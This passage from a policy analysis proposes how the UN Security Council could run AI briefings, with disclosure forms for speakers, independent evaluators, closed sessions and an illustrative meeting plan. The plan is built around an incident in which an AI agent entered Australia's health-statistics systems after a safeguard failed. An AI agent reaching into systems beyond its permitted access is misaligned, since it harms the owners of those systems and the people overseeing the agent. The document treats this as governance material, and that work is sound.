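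Neither group can force the Council to act, and neither negotiates texts at its meetings. But the meetings give the diplomats who draft mandates detailed information, which for AI may be more valuable than more speeches by ministers. Security Council Report suggests that the technology group could also meet after a serious incident, with the UN's disarmament office coordinating, and could invite companies as well as UN experts.

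It also suggests that the chairs circulate summaries that don't say who took which position, for members' internal use. This is too private for meetings with AI companies. The women's group shows that publication is possible, and a company that speaks to diplomats privately should at least expect the public to know that it attended and which subjects came up.

Governments outside the Council can also help sustain attention to a subject. A "group of friends" on climate and security, open to every UN member, receives regular briefings on the climate group's work. Two groups of friends deal with AI, but they focus on development and countries' capacity to use the technology. Security Council Report proposes a new one on AI and security, which would give countries such as Australia and Singapore a place to follow the Council's work without holding a seat.

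### When would AI threaten the peace?

The Council has never said what kind of AI incident would justify a finding under Article 39, and the Center on International Cooperation wants members to clarify this. Under such guidance, members might consider whether the harm crosses borders, whether the affected state can stop it alone, and whether anyone can switch the system off.

The Council has made a general finding before. In January 1992 it met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government, and its president read out an agreed statement declaring that the spread of all weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace and security. Resolution 1540 turned that idea into duties for every state twelve years later. During the 2025 debate, Morocco suggested a similar approach to AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

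Permanent members have good reason to resist broader guidance, because clear criteria would limit their freedom to judge each crisis as it comes and could one day apply to their own companies or armed forces. Guidance could also do harm if members agreed on a threshold so high that it became an excuse to ignore everything below it.

Separate national statements would be easier to get. When states disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, the UN published a collection of their individual positions in 2021. Australia, Estonia and Japan used theirs to explain when they thought the Security Council could act. Governments could do the same for AI without a vote. The collection would show how far apart Council members are before an emergency arises, though it would not bind the Council.

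### Disclosure and an independent reply

Disclosure of speakers' interests is the easiest improvement in the table to make. Without a vote, a Council president could attach a one-page form to each invitation, asking speakers about their employers, shareholdings, research funding and paid advisory work, and circulate the answers with the concept note. A permanent requirement could go into the Council's note on its working methods, which members last revised in December 2024 and can change only by agreement.

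The United States House of Representatives has a comparable rule. Private witnesses must declare relevant federal grants and money from foreign governments. Since 2021, they must also declare whether they are officers or advisers of an organisation with an interest in the hearing. Fei-Fei Li would have had to declare her company, World Labs, under such a rule. The rule might not have covered Yejin Choi's research post at Nvidia, so a form for the Council should ask about all paid work.

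Disclosure helps members see why a speaker might be wrong, but to check the speaker's claims they need someone else who has seen the evidence. Iraq is the best precedent for this kind of check.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Security Council satellite images of a munitions depot and said that Iraq had cleaned up the site before UN inspectors arrived. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council that the movements in the images could just as easily have been routine. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

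Blix and ElBaradei could contradict a permanent member in public because their teams had been to the sites and examined the documents. The Council had unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Their answers did not prevent the invasion, but members heard them before deciding whether to support it. The United States and Britain withdrew their draft resolution when they could not win enough support.

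Inspectors need independence as well as access. An earlier UN commission in Iraq relied on staff lent by governments, and it lost credibility after reports that American intelligence had used it for spying. Blix's inspectors were UN employees, and Iraqi oil revenue paid for their work. AI evaluators have no comparable source of money, and METR, the best known of them, can work inside companies only with their permission. Pairing an executive with an outside evaluator would therefore improve a briefing only to the extent that the company had given the evaluator access.

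A veto can end a stronger arrangement, as happened with chemical weapons in Syria. In 2015 the Council voted unanimously to create a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was behind chemical attacks there. The team blamed Islamic State for some attacks and the Syrian government for others, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal that autumn. The organisation's members later voted to let it identify attackers without the Council.

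The experts who serve the committee on resolution 1540 have lasted much longer, and their mandate runs until 2032. They examine governments' reports on their laws and controls, and help match states that need assistance with states that offer it. They do not inspect laboratories or accuse anyone. They pose little threat to any permanent member, which probably helps explain why they have lasted.

The same trade-off would apply to AI. The Council could probably keep a group that collected governments' reports on AI incidents. Keeping a group that could demand logs from OpenAI or DeepSeek would be much harder, because the United States or China could end the group after its first unwelcome finding.

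### What closed sessions can add

In October 2021 Kenya and the UN's office on genocide prevention held a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech with Facebook, TikTok, Twitter and the digital rights group Access Now. Security Council Report thinks the private setting allowed a more candid discussion of the companies' internal policies than a public one would have.

Members can act even faster after an incident. Their private consultations include a standing item, "any other business", under which a member can raise a subject without general agreement. Estonia, Britain and the United States used it in March 2020 to discuss a cyberattack on Georgia. The Secretariat can also use this item, for instance if an AI agent broke into a peacekeeping mission's computers.

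After a public briefing, critics can compare a speaker's words with the company's conduct. A closed session removes this safeguard, one of the few that public briefings have, and a company could also use the session for lobbying. A closed session therefore works best as an addition to a public one on the same subject, with an independent expert present.

### An illustration: one meeting on AI agents that cross borders

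This design is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It uses only formats and powers that the Council already has.

The subject is what a government needs to know when an AI agent from another country enters computer systems on its territory. This is much narrower than the subject of the 2025 concept note. It also builds on incident reporting, the request that has met the least opposition. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman wanted a system to report and classify incidents. Brazil is wary of concentrating discussion of AI in the Council but accepts that the Council should be ready to respond to actual incidents.

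A member holding the presidency would convene a public briefing in the morning under the usual general heading and host a closed Arria-formula meeting in the afternoon. It would not seek an agreed text, so there would be nothing to veto.

Four people would speak in the morning, for seven minutes each:

- an Australian official, on the OpenAI agent that accessed the country's health statistics
- a senior OpenAI engineer who worked on the response
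- an outside evaluator who has read at least some of the company's records
- a member of the Scientific Panel, presenting only findings that the Panel has adopted

After the members' statements, each speaker would have three minutes to answer questions. In the afternoon, technical staff and diplomats would meet without prepared speeches. The president would also invite a Chinese developer to that session and publish the names of everyone invited, including those who declined. That would avoid confusion like that over DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026.

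| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before | The president invites the speakers and sends them the disclosure form and the questions |
| Two weeks before | Members receive the concept note, the completed forms and two pages from each speaker listing the main factual claims, who holds the evidence and who has checked it |
| The day | Public briefing in the morning, closed session in the afternoon |
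| One week after | The president publishes a summary of the closed session, without attributing remarks |
| Six months after | The convening state reports on what the speakers and governments have done |

The papers circulated before a meeting are as important as the speeches. Sending them out two weeks ahead would give a small delegation time to send the claims to a university at home and prepare its own question. The British and Korean concept notes allowed much less time.

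The president would ask the speakers and members to address five questions:

1. When did the company discover that its agent had entered the system, and when did it tell the owner and the government?
2. What could Australia not find out without the company's help?
3. Which records has the outside evaluator seen, and what did the company withhold?
4. Which safeguard failed, and how has the company tested its replacement?
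5. What should a government receive within three days of such an incident, and from whom?

The design has weak points. OpenAI could send a lawyer or refuse to come, and the Council couldn't compel it to do otherwise. An investigation in Australia might limit what the official could say. The United States might see the meeting as an attack on an American company, which is a reason to limit the questions to reporting and to include the Chinese developer. If no outsider had examined the records, the evaluator could only explain what an examination would require.

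Little money is needed. The UN already provides the chamber and the interpreters, and the convening state could pay the travel costs of speakers who need help. The larger burden is the time of a few diplomats over eight months, which would be noticeable in a small mission.

Another state would hold the presidency by the six-month date, so the convening state would write to the Council and ask for its letter to become an official document, as any UN member can. It would first send a draft to the speakers for correction. The letter would list each undertaking from the public meeting and what had happened since, such as whether OpenAI had handed over the records it promised and whether any government had set a deadline for reporting incidents. It would also list any question a speaker had not answered, with a blank space beside it. The technology expert group could then discuss the letter at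 its next meeting.
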